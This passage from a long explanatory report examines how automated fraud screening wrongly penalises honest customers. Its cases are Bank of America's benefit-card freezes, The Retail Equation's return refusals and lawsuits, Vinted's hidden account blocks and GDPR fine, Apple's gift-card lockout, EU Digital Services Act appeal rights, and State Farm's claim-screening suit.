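That decision, a 105-page order, came on 18 August 2026. Curiel rejected most of the bank's request to avoid a trial, as the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) also reported. The plaintiffs can seek treble and punitive damages. According to Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), a notice from one of the plaintiffs' law firms, Curiel found "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank had acted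 with malice or oppression. He has not found that it did, and a jury could decide either way.

The other lead law firm, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, published a stronger accusation from Michael Rubin, a lawyer at Altshuler Berzon. He said the plaintiffs contend that the bank designed the filter to protect its profits, not to detect fraud. The bank maintains that it was fighting fraud.

The August order is the latest known ruling in the California case, and neither firm gave a trial date. A separate lawsuit concerns the bank's benefit cards in Nevada. In January 2026, a federal judge there allowed most of the claims by 123 named plaintiffs to continue, including claims under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

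## Refused shop returns and The Retail Equation

The Retail Equation is an American company whose software advises shops on whether to accept a return. A customer it flags may have to keep unwanted goods, and the shop may refuse their returns for months afterwards. Bank of America's customers could rely on a federal law that required the bank to investigate, but American shoppers who change their mind about a purchase usually have only the shop's own returns policy. From 2020, shoppers whose returns had been refused tried to use credit-reporting law against the company, but a federal court in California rejected the attempt.

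### At the returns counter

On 9 July 2019 Shadi Hayden tried to return something to Sephora, a cosmetics chain. According to her lawyers' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Wolfson, Maya and colleagues, 2020), a sales assistant entered the transaction into the shop's computer and received a message from The Retail Equation. The assistant told Hayden that the shop was declining the return on that company's recommendation, and gave her a printout with The Retail Equation's contact details.

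The company's own account, in The Retail Equation's *Was your return denied?*, is similar. A return at a shop that uses the software goes roughly as follows:

1. The assistant scans the receipt, if there is one, and may also scan a driving licence or other identity card.
2. The shop sends the request to The Retail Equation. The software uses the identity number or means of payment to find the customer's earlier purchases and returns.
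3. The software checks the request against the retailer's rules and looks for signs of fraud or abuse. TWICE, a trade magazine for consumer electronics, describes a comparison of dozens of variables.
4. The software recommends that the shop approve the return, warn the customer or refuse. The retailer chooses how much risk it will tolerate.

After a warning, the shop may refuse later returns, and once it refuses one, it may also reject others for a period. The shoppers who sued say the software gives each customer a "risk score", another name for a fraud score. In its published answers, the company mentions predictive models and recommendations but not a score.

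Formally, the shop makes the decision. In practice, an assistant who just follows the recommendation on the screen adds no human review.

Hayden learned of the refusal at once and knew which company had recommended it, whereas some of Bank of America's customers discovered a freeze only when a shop declined their card. But the printout, as her lawyers describe it, didn't explain what she had done to cause the refusal.

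### The 1% of shoppers

The Retail Equation (2022) says that shops warn or refuse about 1% of consumers. In its later online answers, the company says it recommends a warning or refusal "about 1% of the time", which is a share of return requests. The two figures can differ because some consumers make many more requests than others.

Even 1% could be a lot of people. The Retail Equation, which also operates as Appriss Retail, says in a product announcement that it has data on 250 million customer IDs (Appriss Retail, 2026). One per cent of those would be 2.5 million IDs, although one person may have several and many may be inactive.

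The company doesn't claim that all of the 1% are thieves. It gives two general reasons for a warning or refusal. The request may break the retailer's policy, for example because it is late, or the customer's history may suggest fraud or abuse. Its examples of fraud include returning stolen goods and forging a receipt, and its example of abuse is buying clothes to wear in Instagram photos and then returning them.

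A brochure from Appriss Retail lists another aim, to "reduce the number of unprofitable consumers". An honest person who returns half of what they buy could be unprofitable without breaking any rule. The brochure also reports an 8.2% fall in the value of returns, but that would include returns that honest customers gave up on, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to less fraud.

Appriss Retail's announcement also puts the accuracy of its return decisions at 99.99%, without defining accuracy. Taken literally, that would mean 100 mistakes in a million decisions, counting both honest customers refused and frauds missed. TWICE puts the cost of fraud and abuse at $3.82 to $6.20 per $100 of returns. If a similar share of return requests were fraudulent or abusive, there would be at least 38,200 such requests in a million. Software that flagged only 1%, or 10,000, would miss at least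 28,200.

These estimates come from different years, and a share of value isn't the same as a share of requests. Still, the gap is so large that the 99.99% figure probably measures something else, such as how often the software correctly applies each retailer's settings. That figure is not good evidence that refused customers are guilty.

There is a reasonable argument for judging customers individually. A shop that stops taking returns without a receipt penalises everyone who has lost one, while a shop that can identify the worst abusers may be able to stay generous to the rest. Software may also be more consistent than sales assistants, who might be influenced by a customer's appearance. But consistency doesn't help an honest customer if the pattern the software looks for is a poor sign of fraud. Mastercard has advised shops to be suspicious of frequent returns, same-day returns and items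 without their original packaging. Someone who gets home and finds that their new shoes don't fit could easily return them the same day without the original packaging.

### The data behind a refusal

The company and the people suing it disagree about what the software examines. The allegations in this table come from the complaint in *Hannum*, a lawsuit that five shoppers filed in Pennsylvania through their lawyers, Johns, Wolfson and colleagues (*Complaint*, 2021).

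| Data | The company's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and returns at the same retailer | Used, including how often, how much and whether there was a receipt | Used |
| History at other retailers | Not used in a recommendation, except for brands affiliated with the retailer | Used |
| Identity card | Typically supplies the ID number, expiry date, name, address and date of birth, but not race or gender | Supplies everything on the card, including race, sex and photograph |
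| Relatives and associates | Not used, because the software considers only the customer's own history | Used when the company links people by address, family name or other data |
| Other customers in the shop at the time | Not used | Used |

The allegations about relatives and bystanders rest on the company's patents. One patent describes using the returns of other people the company links to the customer, for instance by a shared address or surname. If the software works this way, a shopper could lose a refund because of a brother's returns, and correcting their own record would not help. But companies often patent methods they never use, so the patent doesn't prove that the software does this.

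It is also unclear whether return decisions draw on other retailers' data. The Retail Equation says its models use a customer's history "from only that retailer". Yet Appriss Retail advertises that its return decisions are built on more than 20 years of "cross-retailer transaction data". Both statements could be true if the company develops its models on pooled data and applies them to one retailer's records at a time. If so, a shopper refused by one retailer can still return goods at others, which makes the system less harmful than a shared fraud database. The plaintiffs fear that one refusal marks a customer at every shop using the software.

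### Disputing a refusal

A customer whose return is refused can ask The Retail Equation for a Retail Activity Report, using the transaction number on the printout. The company emails a list of the transactions it considered. If one is wrong, the customer can report it, and the company passes the complaint to the retailer.

The retailer makes the final decision. The Retail Equation says it cannot override a refusal or issue a refund. Appriss Retail's *Privacy Notice* (2026) likewise tells people to contact the retailer to exercise their privacy rights over data that the company handles for a shop.

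The retailer may not accept responsibility either. NBC News' *Stores use secret shopper score to track and decline returns* describes a Best Buy customer who bought three phone cases in different colours for his sons, expecting to return the extras within the shop's 90-day limit. Best Buy refused and barred him from all returns and exchanges for a year, though he said he had just spent $5,000 on appliances there. His Retail Activity Report listed only the three cases, worth about $87. The Retail Equation declined his request to lift the ban, and when he appealed to Best Buy, it sent him back to The Retail Equation.

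For shops, sending complaints elsewhere can be a selling point. Appriss Retail has advertised that sales assistants using its products can "deflect consumer conflicts".

The phone-case customer had a further problem, because the report may have contained no errors. A dispute process for errors can remove a return that somebody else made or correct a price from $870 to $87, but it can't help a customer who disputes only the conclusion. Suppose a parent buys school shoes in three sizes several times a year and returns two pairs each time. The parent is honest and the entries are accurate, but the pattern may look like abuse. To contest a refusal, the parent needs to know which pattern caused it and to reach someone who can accept an explanation.

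The company advises refused customers to return fewer and less expensive items. That might prevent another refusal, but it won't get the parent a refund for these shoes.

Shoppers would find a published limit easier to accept. *Knowledge at Wharton*, a business school magazine, reports research in which shoppers preferred clear return rules even when those rules were restrictive. Announcing a maximum of ten returns without a receipt each year helps professional thieves somewhat, but it also lets the parent know to keep receipts.

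### Hayden v. The Retail Equation

Hayden sued in July 2020, and the next month her lawyers expanded the case to 13 shoppers and 13 retailers, including Gap, CVS and Home Depot. A judge dismissed the claims against The Retail Equation in July 2021 because the complaint was "too vague" about what data the company collected, according to Law360's *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al*. The plaintiffs tried again with more detail, including the allegations about relatives and bystanders.

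In their main legal argument, refused shoppers claimed the protections of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law best known for regulating credit bureaus, which tell lenders how reliably people repay their debts. The Act requires a "consumer reporting agency" to take reasonable steps to keep its reports accurate, to show people their files and to reinvestigate information that they dispute.

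Everything depended on whether the score was a "consumer report". Under the Act, a report must pass two tests. It must contain information about matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation. Someone must also use or collect that information to help decide whether the person is eligible for one of the following:

- credit or insurance for personal, family or household purposes
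- employment
- any other purpose that a separate section of the Act authorises

In *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 4 May 2022), Judge David Carter ruled that the score failed the second test. He reasoned that credit means a right to pay later, which a shop considering a return isn't offering because it already has the customer's money.

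The plaintiffs replied that the customer was the creditor, because the shop owed the customer a refund. Carter answered that the Act concerns the *consumer's* eligibility for credit, and on the plaintiffs' theory the shop received the credit. He also rejected a comparison with store credit cards, because a voucher for returned goods does not let anyone delay a payment.

The plaintiffs had also found a contract that described the company as a "consumer reporting agency" producing "consumer reports" for L Brands, then the owner of Bath & Body Works. Carter held that the label did not matter if the scores served none of the purposes in the Act.

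The company is also the only retail entry in the CFPB's *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025). The listing is limited evidence that the Act covers the company because, according to the CFPB's web page for the list (*List of consumer reporting companies*, 2025), the CFPB includes companies that merely offer people access to their data, relies on companies' own descriptions and does not decide whether the Act covers them.

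### Testing the court's reasoning

Carter's answer on credit is convincing. A refund returns money the customer has already paid, so it cannot reasonably be called a loan.

His treatment of the third category is less complete. He quoted "any other purpose" but discussed only credit before concluding that the scores served none of the listed purposes. The section those words refer to allows a company to supply a report to a business that has a legitimate need for it in a transaction the consumer initiated. A customer who asks a shop to take back a pair of boots has arguably initiated such a transaction. A fraud score also bears on a person's character, and a customer whom a shop bars from returns for a year has plainly become ineligible to make them.

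The Act has been applied to other fraud checks in shops. TeleCheck, which advises retailers on whether to accept a customer's cheque, agreed in 2014 to pay $3.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had mishandled disputes under the Act. Like The Retail Equation, it tells shops whether to trust a customer.

There are good replies to this argument. Carter was ruling on the case before him, and the plaintiffs' arguments recorded in his order were about credit. Courts have sometimes read the third category narrowly, because a broad reading could turn almost any business record about a person into a consumer report. The Retail Equation could also argue that, like an outside fraud department, it uses only a retailer's own records and follows the retailer's instructions. The Act does not treat a company's account of its own dealings with a customer as a consumer report, but that exception less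 clearly covers a contractor that adds a prediction.

Another court could therefore reach a different result, and Carter's ruling does not bind other judges. The CFPB is unlikely to settle the question soon. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the American law firm Goodwin, reports that the bureau withdrew a proposal to treat data brokers that sell sensitive information as consumer reporting agencies. The bureau also largely suspended new rules and enforcement on credit reporting in 2025.

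The shoppers might have been disappointed even if they had won. The Act requires agencies to reinvestigate disputed facts, but it does not generally require them to disclose risk scores other than credit scores. The phone-case customer would have gained a stronger right to correct his purchase history, but his complaint was not about errors in that history. The shop would also have had to formally notify him that it had acted on a report, which he already knew.

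### The privacy claim and the end of the cases

Carter also permanently dismissed most of the other claims. California's privacy statute lets individuals sue when poor security exposes their data, but the shops had shared the data on purpose to fight fraud. He dismissed the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because the plaintiffs' claim for invasion of privacy already offered an adequate legal remedy.

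That privacy claim survived against both the company and the shops. Carter acknowledged that courts often treat sharing customer data as routine commercial behaviour, but the plaintiffs had alleged something more serious, that the company judged shoppers partly by their relatives and by whoever else was in the shop. Only the defendants knew how far the practice went, so he thought it too early to dismiss the claim. He assumed the allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage, and did not decide whether they were.

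Shoppers could win compensation through the surviving claim for how the company gathered information about them, but a ruling on it would not determine whether a particular refusal was a mistake. Carter also dismissed the related requests for a court order to change the practice.

The *Hannum* plaintiffs also failed to establish a right to dispute their scores. They sued The Retail Equation and several retailers in July 2021, after shops including Best Buy, Dick's Sporting Goods and Famous Footwear refused their returns or gave them warnings. Their complaint does not describe the goods or the plaintiffs' earlier returns, so an outsider cannot judge whether the software made a mistake.

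In September 2022, the judge sent the claims against Best Buy and Dick's to arbitration, a private process that the shops' terms required, according to Law360's *Hannum et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2021). The judge also dismissed out-of-state shoppers' claims against other retailers because the Pennsylvania court lacked authority over those retailers in such cases. Those shoppers could file again elsewhere.

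Neither case is known to have reached a trial verdict or public settlement. More than six years after Hayden sued, there is no public finding on how often the software wrongly flags honest customers.

### Photographs, AI and closed accounts

An online shop often has to judge a refund claim without seeing the goods. Posting back a cheap plate may cost more than the plate is worth, so the shop may accept a photograph of the damage instead. AI image generators have made such photographs much weaker evidence. A customer can use one to add a crack to a photograph of an intact plate, then get a refund and keep the plate.

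A shop can respond with a second AI system that looks for signs of a generated image, but this system can also flag honest customers. Suppose customers send 10,000 damage photographs, of which 2% are fake, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 3% of the genuine photographs. It flags 180 fakes and 294 genuine photographs, so 62% of the flagged customers did receive a damaged item.

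These customers are in a better position than someone with a bad fraud score, because the shop is asking about a specific piece of evidence and they still have the plate. The shop can ask for a short video or another photograph, or pay for them to send the plate back, and an honest customer can do any of these.

AI checks of returned goods can work in a similar way. A camera in the warehouse photographs the contents of a parcel, and software compares them with the product the shop sold. If the parcel contains old trainers instead of new ones, the shop can send the customer the picture. But the picture does not prove who made the switch. A courier may have stolen the new pair, or an earlier customer may have returned the old pair without anyone noticing. A person should check the parcel's weight on each journey and consider the customer's explanation before the shop calls the return fraudulent.

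AI is also taking over more of the investigators' work. In May 2026 Appriss Retail released Sidekick, an AI agent that looks for unusual transactions, opens fraud investigations and assigns cases to staff. The company says investigators can get answers in less than five minutes instead of 45. A tool this fast could also help shops review complaints from refused customers, but the uses the company announced are for finding and preventing losses.

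Some online retailers, including Amazon and the British clothing retailer Asos, have closed the accounts of customers who return too much. Closing an account stops the customer from buying as well as returning, and may cut off access to old orders and gift balances. Lockouts from platform accounts cause the same problem.

### When a shop has to take goods back

In the United States, a shop can generally choose whether to take back goods that aren't faulty. It can refuse returns from people with high fraud scores if its policy allows. State law may require the shop to make that policy clear. California, for example, requires shops to display restrictions on refunds, and a shop that fails to do so may have to refund goods returned within 30 days of purchase.

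California prosecutors used the disclosure rules against Best Buy. The shop had invited dissatisfied customers to return their purchases without mentioning The Retail Equation or the annual limit on returns, according to *Best Buy Stores LP Settles $633,500 Consumer Lawsuit Over Pricing Accuracy* (San Diego County District Attorney's Office, 2021). Best Buy stopped using The Retail Equation in April 2018 after meeting the prosecutors. In 2021 it agreed to pay $633,570, including $75,000 in restitution, and to describe its returns policy more clearly. The payment also settled claims about inaccurate prices, and Best Buy did not admit liability. The settlement did not give customers a right to appeal against a refused return.

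Faulty goods are different because American state laws generally imply a promise that goods will be fit for their ordinary use, although sellers can often exclude it by selling goods "as is". If the promise applies and a new kettle doesn't heat water, the shop can test the kettle or ask whether the customer broke it, but a fraud score based on the customer's history of returning clothes can't settle either question.

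European law gives customers stronger rights over faulty goods. A seller in the European Union is liable for at least two years if goods were defective on delivery. If a defect appears in the first year, the law normally presumes it was there on delivery unless the seller proves otherwise. The customer can usually demand a repair or replacement first, and a price reduction or refund if that fails. The UK also gives customers 30 days to reject most faulty goods for a full refund. A retailer can't take these rights away through its returns policy.

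EU customers who buy online also have 14 days after delivery to withdraw from most purchases without giving a reason, and another 14 days to send the goods back. The right does not cover purchases made in a physical shop, and exceptions include personalised goods and perishable food. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required online sellers to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function on their websites and to acknowledge each withdrawal.

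A seller cannot lawfully deny this right because of a fraud score. The customer needs no reason to withdraw, so suspicion about their motives is usually irrelevant. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this view in 2016, in the case of a man who bought mattresses online, found them cheaper elsewhere and withdrew when the seller refused to match the price. The court allowed exceptions only in rare cases, such as malicious conduct towards the seller. A long record of returns would not normally justify an exception.

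The law's remedies for abuse depend on the goods returned. The seller can withhold the refund until it receives the goods or proof that the customer sent them. It can deduct the value a dress lost because the customer wore it to a party, and it can refuse the refund if the box contains a brick instead of the dress. An AI system may help to spot a stain or a brick, but the seller needs evidence about that particular parcel.

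Closing an account does not cancel these rights either. The customer can still withdraw from an order that has already arrived, and the seller is still liable if the goods later prove faulty. A shop may usually decline future orders, provided it does not discriminate unlawfully. The law is less settled on whether a shop may close an account *because* the customer used the right to withdraw, since the threat of closure could discourage people from using that right.

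A refused customer in the EU should therefore tell the seller that they are withdrawing from the contract or that the goods are faulty. Otherwise the seller may treat the request as an ordinary return under its own policy, and can still refuse it because of a fraud score.

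## Blocked online accounts at Vinted and Apple

A seller's income or access to a family's photographs can depend on an online account, so blocking the account on suspicion can do far more harm than refusing a return. Vinted, a Lithuanian marketplace for second-hand clothes, hid some users' activity from other people without telling the users affected. Lithuania's data protection authority fined it €2,385,276 in July 2024, and the courts have not yet settled the case. Apple locked an Australian customer's account in December 2025 after he tried to redeem a gift card, and restored it within days of his complaint spreading online. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives many blocked users a right to reasons and an appeal, but it may not help a buyer suspected of payment or refund fraud.

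### A block that the user cannot see

In a ruling of 12 November 2025, Lithuania's highest administrative court, the Lietuvos vyriausiasis administracinis teismas (2025), describes how the method Vinted called "shadow blocking" worked.

A seller under Vinted's hidden block could still see their own listings, messages and forum posts, but ordinary users could not. Other people under a hidden block could see the listings, which made the block harder to notice. Vinted also limited the seller's ability to buy and monitored visits to the site so it could extend the block to the seller's other accounts. After 30 days, it blocked the account completely and told the seller about the complete block but not the hidden one.

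For that month the seller had no decision to contest. They might reasonably have assumed that nobody wanted the coat and cut the price.

Vinted said the method made malicious users harmless, since they would get little attention and, it hoped, leave without realising they had been blocked. Its advantage over an ordinary block is probably that it delays fraudsters, who can open another account the same day if they learn of a block. But an ordinary block protects other users from the existing account equally well. A professional fraudster can also detect a hidden block by looking for the listing from a second account, which an honest seller has no reason to do.

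The court's ruling explains what the block did, but not whether software or an employee chose the accounts.

### Three years to answer a complaint

One of the blocked users, a woman in France whom the court calls C. B. M., said Vinted had blocked her account after she made three sales. On 29 January 2021 she asked the company to delete the account, because she saw no point in leaving her bank details with a site she could not use.

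Vinted refused the next day. It replied that she had not given a legal ground for deletion, that she had broken its rules, without identifying which one, and that it kept blocked users' data to protect the platform.

She complained to the French data protection authority, which passed the case to Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate because Vinted is based there. The complaint reached the Inspectorate eight months later. Vinted again cited unspecified breaches of its rules. It first told the Inspectorate in July 2022, more than 17 months after her complaint, that it had put her under a hidden block.

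On 5 February 2024, the Inspectorate found that Vinted had used her data unlawfully and had explained its refusal badly. Neither finding settled whether she had broken a rule, so she still had no independent answer to that question after three years.

### Why the hidden block was unlawful

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Vinted relied on its "legitimate interest" in protecting the platform and its users. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the person's interests must not outweigh the company's.

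The Inspectorate accepted that blocking abusive users could be a legitimate aim, according to *One-stop-shop Case Digest Legitimate interest*, McIntyre's (2026) review for the European Data Protection Board. But the hidden block failed the other two conditions, because Vinted could have protected the platform by less intrusive means, and because users could not reasonably have expected the block and it harmed them disproportionately.

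The Inspectorate explained the fine in *A company operating an online second-hand clothing trading and exchange platform is fined* (2024). It penalised Vinted for the hidden blocks, for responding poorly to people who asked it to delete their data, and for failing to show how it had handled a request for access to data. The Inspectorate took into account that the breaches had lasted a long time and affected many people in several countries.

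The access request came from another French user, A. L. By the time the Inspectorate asked about it, Vinted had automatically deleted the correspondence. The company argued that the Inspectorate had not asked for those records earlier. Vinted faced a real difficulty, because the GDPR also requires companies to delete data they no longer need. But once a firm has deleted the correspondence, nobody can check how it treated the customer.

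### Whether the fine survived the appeal

As far as is publicly known, no court has yet upheld or overturned the fine. Vinted told the news agency AFP that the fine set "a new precedent that goes beyond both current legislation and industry practice", according to DW's *Vinted second-hand platform slapped with hefty fine*.

Vinted separately challenged the Inspectorate's findings and the fine. In May 2025 a regional court upheld the findings. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the court's view that "the deliberate non-disclosure of information to the user" conflicts with the GDPR. The challenge to the fine was on hold until the ruling on the findings became final, according to *Vinted improperly handled personal data, Lithuanian court rules* (2025) by the broadcaster LRT. Vinted told LRT that it no longer used the blocking measures at issue.

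Vinted appealed, and in November 2025 the Supreme Administrative Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal is a test case for 54 similar disputes, and the Supreme Administrative Court suspended the proceedings until it gets an answer, according to its summary, *In a model case concerning the processing of personal data by “Vinted”* (2026). The EU court published the questions in February 2026, as MLex's *Lithuanian data protection questions in Vinted case published by ECJ* (2026) reported. There is no known judgment yet.

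Vinted's privacy policy said it would use people's data to enforce blocks, but it did not mention hidden blocks. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked whether this gave people enough notice. If not, Vinted might still rely on a GDPR exception that applies when informing someone would seriously damage the purpose of using the data. The court noted that a company must prove this damage and still have a lawful basis. The answer could also affect other firms that keep their fraud checks secret.

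Individual complaints still move slowly. In May 2026, the Inspectorate decided a complaint it had received from Spain in December 2022 (Valstybinė duomenų apsaugos inspekcija, 2026). Vinted had blocked two accounts belonging to the same man and refused to delete his data. The Inspectorate agreed that Vinted could keep the data, partly to stop him from registering again.

But the Inspectorate found the explanation inadequate. Vinted was using the man's data for four purposes and had told him about only one, enforcing the block. The Inspectorate reasoned that someone who learns a company's other reasons only during the case cannot judge whether to complain or argue their case properly from the start. It imposed no further penalty because it had already fined Vinted in 2024 for the same kind of breach.

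### The gift card and the locked Apple account

Paris Buttfield-Addison, who has written more than 20 books, many of them about programming for Apple devices, had held his Apple account for about 25 years when Apple locked it. Nearly everything known about the lockout, including what Apple's staff told him, comes from his own posts. Technology blogger Michael Tsai quoted the complaint on 13 December 2025 in *Locked Out of Apple Account Due to Gift Card* (2025), and on 17 December another blogger, Gruber (2025), wrote that Apple had still not resolved the problem. Neither could independently confirm why Apple had locked the account.

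Buttfield-Addison describes the following sequence:

1. He bought a $500 Apple gift card from a large retail chain to pay for online storage.
2. The code did not work. The vendor suggested that someone had probably compromised the card number, and agreed to reissue it.
3. Shortly afterwards, Apple locked his account. The status message said Apple had closed it under the terms for its media services.
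4. Support staff would not say what he had done wrong. One of them suggested that the gift card was the cause.
5. After the story spread, Apple's Executive Relations team contacted him on 14 December. On 18 December an employee on that team told him the problem was fixed.

Apple's staff told him that the lock affected only media and services, but he also could not download his photographs from Apple's storage service or sign back in to its messaging service. He lost access to software and media he had bought. He had backups of his data, but several of his devices were of little use without the account.

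The support staff could open a case and talk to him, but they did not lift the lock or pass the case to Executive Relations. When he asked them to, they told him that "an additional escalation won't lead to a different outcome". One suggested that he plead his case at Apple's office in Sydney. A senior adviser told him to open a new account, but he feared that Apple would connect it to the old one and close that too. It is unclear whether these employees lacked the authority to help or decided not to.

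He also had trouble submitting evidence for his appeal, because Apple's system for sending files required a working Apple account and his was locked.

### What Apple said about the cause

Buttfield-Addison is also the source for Apple's explanation. He says the Executive Relations employee told him that the card had already been redeemed "in some way", and that this had affected his account. The employee advised him to buy gift cards only from Apple, but would not comment on whether cards from its outside suppliers were insecure.

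Buttfield-Addison thought this sounded like gift-card tampering. A thief can copy the code from a card on a shop's shelf, wait for a customer to buy and activate the card, and spend the money first. When the buyer then enters the used code, it may look like an attempt to use a stolen card. Bank of America had similar trouble telling victims from impostors, but Buttfield-Addison had simple evidence, a receipt showing the card's serial number and where he bought it. He says Apple received the receipt.

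He suspected that an automated fraud flag had caused the lock and that ordinary support staff could not override it. That is plausible, but Apple is not known to have confirmed it.

Locking a whole account can be justified if a thief has taken it over, because leaving it open puts the owner's photographs and messages at risk. Apple could then check the owner's identity and unlock the account. If Apple was worried only about the $500, it could have refused the code and paused purchases while it looked at the receipt.

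### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has applied to most online services in the EU since February 2024. It covers companies that store or publish information for their users. Three of its articles help people contest a suspension:

| Duty | What the company must do | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Tell the user what it has restricted, the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term it relied on, any use of automation and how to appeal. | Hosting services, including marketplaces and cloud storage |
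| Internal complaints (Article 20) | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and promptly reverse decisions that were wrong. Qualified staff must supervise, and software alone may not decide. | Online platforms, which publish users' information, except most small firms |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | Cooperate in good faith with a certified body that the user chooses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but cannot bind the platform. | The same platforms |

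The outside body must charge the user nothing or only a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. The user can also go to court at any stage.

The Act requires an employee to supervise the internal complaints process, but it does not explicitly require that person to speak to the user or examine every piece of evidence independently.

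If these rules had applied in 2021, Vinted would have had to tell C. B. M. about the hidden block when it began. The Act's preamble names "shadow banning" as a restriction that requires reasons. McIntyre concludes that Article 17 now prohibits the practice, so a company could no longer call it a legitimate interest, but this is his own view, not the Board's. A platform still need not give reasons if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if it is removing deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam from bots.

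### When the Act protects buyers

Buyers count as users under the Act. But the duties in the table apply when a company acts because *information the user provided* is illegal or breaks its terms. That wording fits a seller's listing much better than a buyer's payment:

| Why the platform suspended the account | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| A seller listed a counterfeit handbag. | Yes |
| A buyer posted an abusive review. | Yes |
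| A buyer sent a fake photograph of damaged goods. | Probably, because the buyer provided the photograph |
| A buyer returned too many parcels. | Doubtful, because the objection is to what the buyer did |
| A buyer's payment received a high fraud score. | Doubtful, for the same reason |

A buyer in either of the last two rows could argue that the return requests or card details they entered were also information they provided. The platform could reply that it objected to a pattern of behaviour, not to anything in that information. These rules generally don't cover a shop that sells only its own goods, so they would not help a customer whose account such a shop closed over returns.

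Buttfield-Addison could not have used the Act from Australia, and an Apple customer in the EU might not have done much better. Apple's cloud storage is a hosting service, but private storage is not an online platform, so the complaint and dispute rules would not cover it. The App Store is an online platform, but a failed gift-card code is very different from a listing or a review.

The GDPR can fill some of this gap. PPC Land describes an Estonian case about a ride-hailing company where drivers' ratings could get passengers suspended. While the regulator examined the system, the company let passengers challenge ratings and introduced human review of automated suspensions. These passengers were buyers, and the case concerned the company's use of their data, not anything they had posted.

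### How often platforms' decisions are reversed

The European Commission reports that outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

The figure covers only people who persisted, as with the Bank of America appeals, so it does not show that half of all suspensions are wrong. The disputes also concerned social media, where a reviewer can usually judge a post by reading it, but a fraud case may depend on payment records that the platform does not want to disclose. The figure still suggests that outside review is worth having, because without it these users would have been left with decisions that an independent body thought wrong.

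### Customers who cannot attract attention

Buttfield-Addison had unusual advantages. He wrote books about Apple's programming languages, helped to run a conference for Apple developers and had friends inside the company, but even they could not get his account unlocked. Executive Relations contacted him only after well-known technology blogs covered the story, and Apple restored the account four days later. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the reversal, but support staff had already told him that escalating the case would make no difference.

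Some of Bank of America's customers also got around a blocked procedure by getting executives' attention. A company that works this way corrects the mistakes that embarrass it, but a retired teacher with the same receipt and locked photographs may get no further than the support line.

The official alternatives are slow. Buttfield-Addison contacted Australian regulators and ombudsmen, but said they took months just to allocate cases. C. B. M. waited three years, and the man in Spain waited more than four from Vinted's refusal to the Inspectorate's decision. Neither had much to gain by then, since a seller who needs the income will have started selling elsewhere long before.

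The Digital Services Act offers users in the EU a faster route if it covers the platform's reason for the block. In October 2026, Interia Biznes' *Blokady konta i oszustwa kupujących. Dziennik donosi o fali skarg na Vinted* relayed a report in *The Guardian* about a wave of complaints from Vinted sellers, some about blocked accounts. Sellers in Britain cannot use the Act's complaint and dispute rules, because it protects only users in the EU.

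## Insurance claims flagged for investigation at State Farm

In December 2022 Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States. She alleged that its fraud-screening software made Black customers wait longer and produce more paperwork than white customers before the company paid their claims. A homeowner whose insurer keeps asking for another estimate may never learn that anyone suspected fraud and has no refusal to appeal, whereas someone locked out of an online account at least knows that the company has acted against them. In September 2023 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. No court has decided whether the allegation is true, and the two sides have spent much of the time since then arguing over access to the software.

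### How insurers sort claims

Traditionally an insurer gave each claim to an adjuster, who inspected the damage and worked out what the policy covered. Many insurers now use software to sort the claims first. For a damaged house, the process usually runs as follows:

1. The homeowner reports the damage and sends photographs.
2. Software compares the claim with the policy and with earlier claims. Signs of possible fraud include a policy bought days before the loss and a photograph that looks AI-generated. The insurer may also check registers that it shares with other insurers.
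3. The insurer pays the simplest claims at once or almost at once. The industry calls these "no touch" or "low touch" claims.
4. An adjuster takes the "high touch" claims, and may visit the house or ask for receipts and repair estimates.
5. If the adjuster or the software suspects fraud, the insurer may pass the claim to its special investigation unit. These investigators can check records, speak to witnesses and, under most American home policies, question the homeowner under oath.

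"High touch" covers complex claims as well as suspicious ones. A collapsed roof needs an adjuster even if nobody doubts the owner's honesty, so a homeowner can't tell from a slow claim whether the insurer suspects them.

Insurers face a lot of fraud. The Association of British Insurers reported 98,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, although insurers decided which claims to count. Sorting claims also lets insurers pay honest customers with simple claims sooner. Asking questions is fairer than refusing a claim because of a score, since the customer has a chance to answer.

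A damaged roof can keep leaking while the insurer investigates the claim. Bank of America had ten business days to resolve a theft report or provisionally return the money, but no comparable federal rule requires a home insurer to advance money for repairs during an investigation.

### Two damaged roofs

Huskey's account appears in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, which her lawyers filed in March 2023 when a second homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined the case. Hail damaged Huskey's roof on 12 June 2021, and she made her first claim with State Farm. She heard nothing until 22 July. An adjuster came in August but would not inspect the outside of the roof, and she had to call several times before the company sent someone who would.

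Nearly four months after she filed the claim, State Farm agreed to pay only for repairs inside the house. She estimated that she had 20 to 30 conversations with the company. The unrepaired roof leaked into her kitchen and two bathrooms.

On 6 March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off a row of four townhouses in Evanston, Illinois. Wynn, who is Black, and a white neighbour in an adjoining house both had State Farm policies, suffered similar damage and filed claims that day. Wynn says the company asked her for documents, estimates and inspections that it did not ask of her neighbour, took about three months longer to process her claim and covered less of the work. Her claim took more than eight months and at least 50 contacts with staff.

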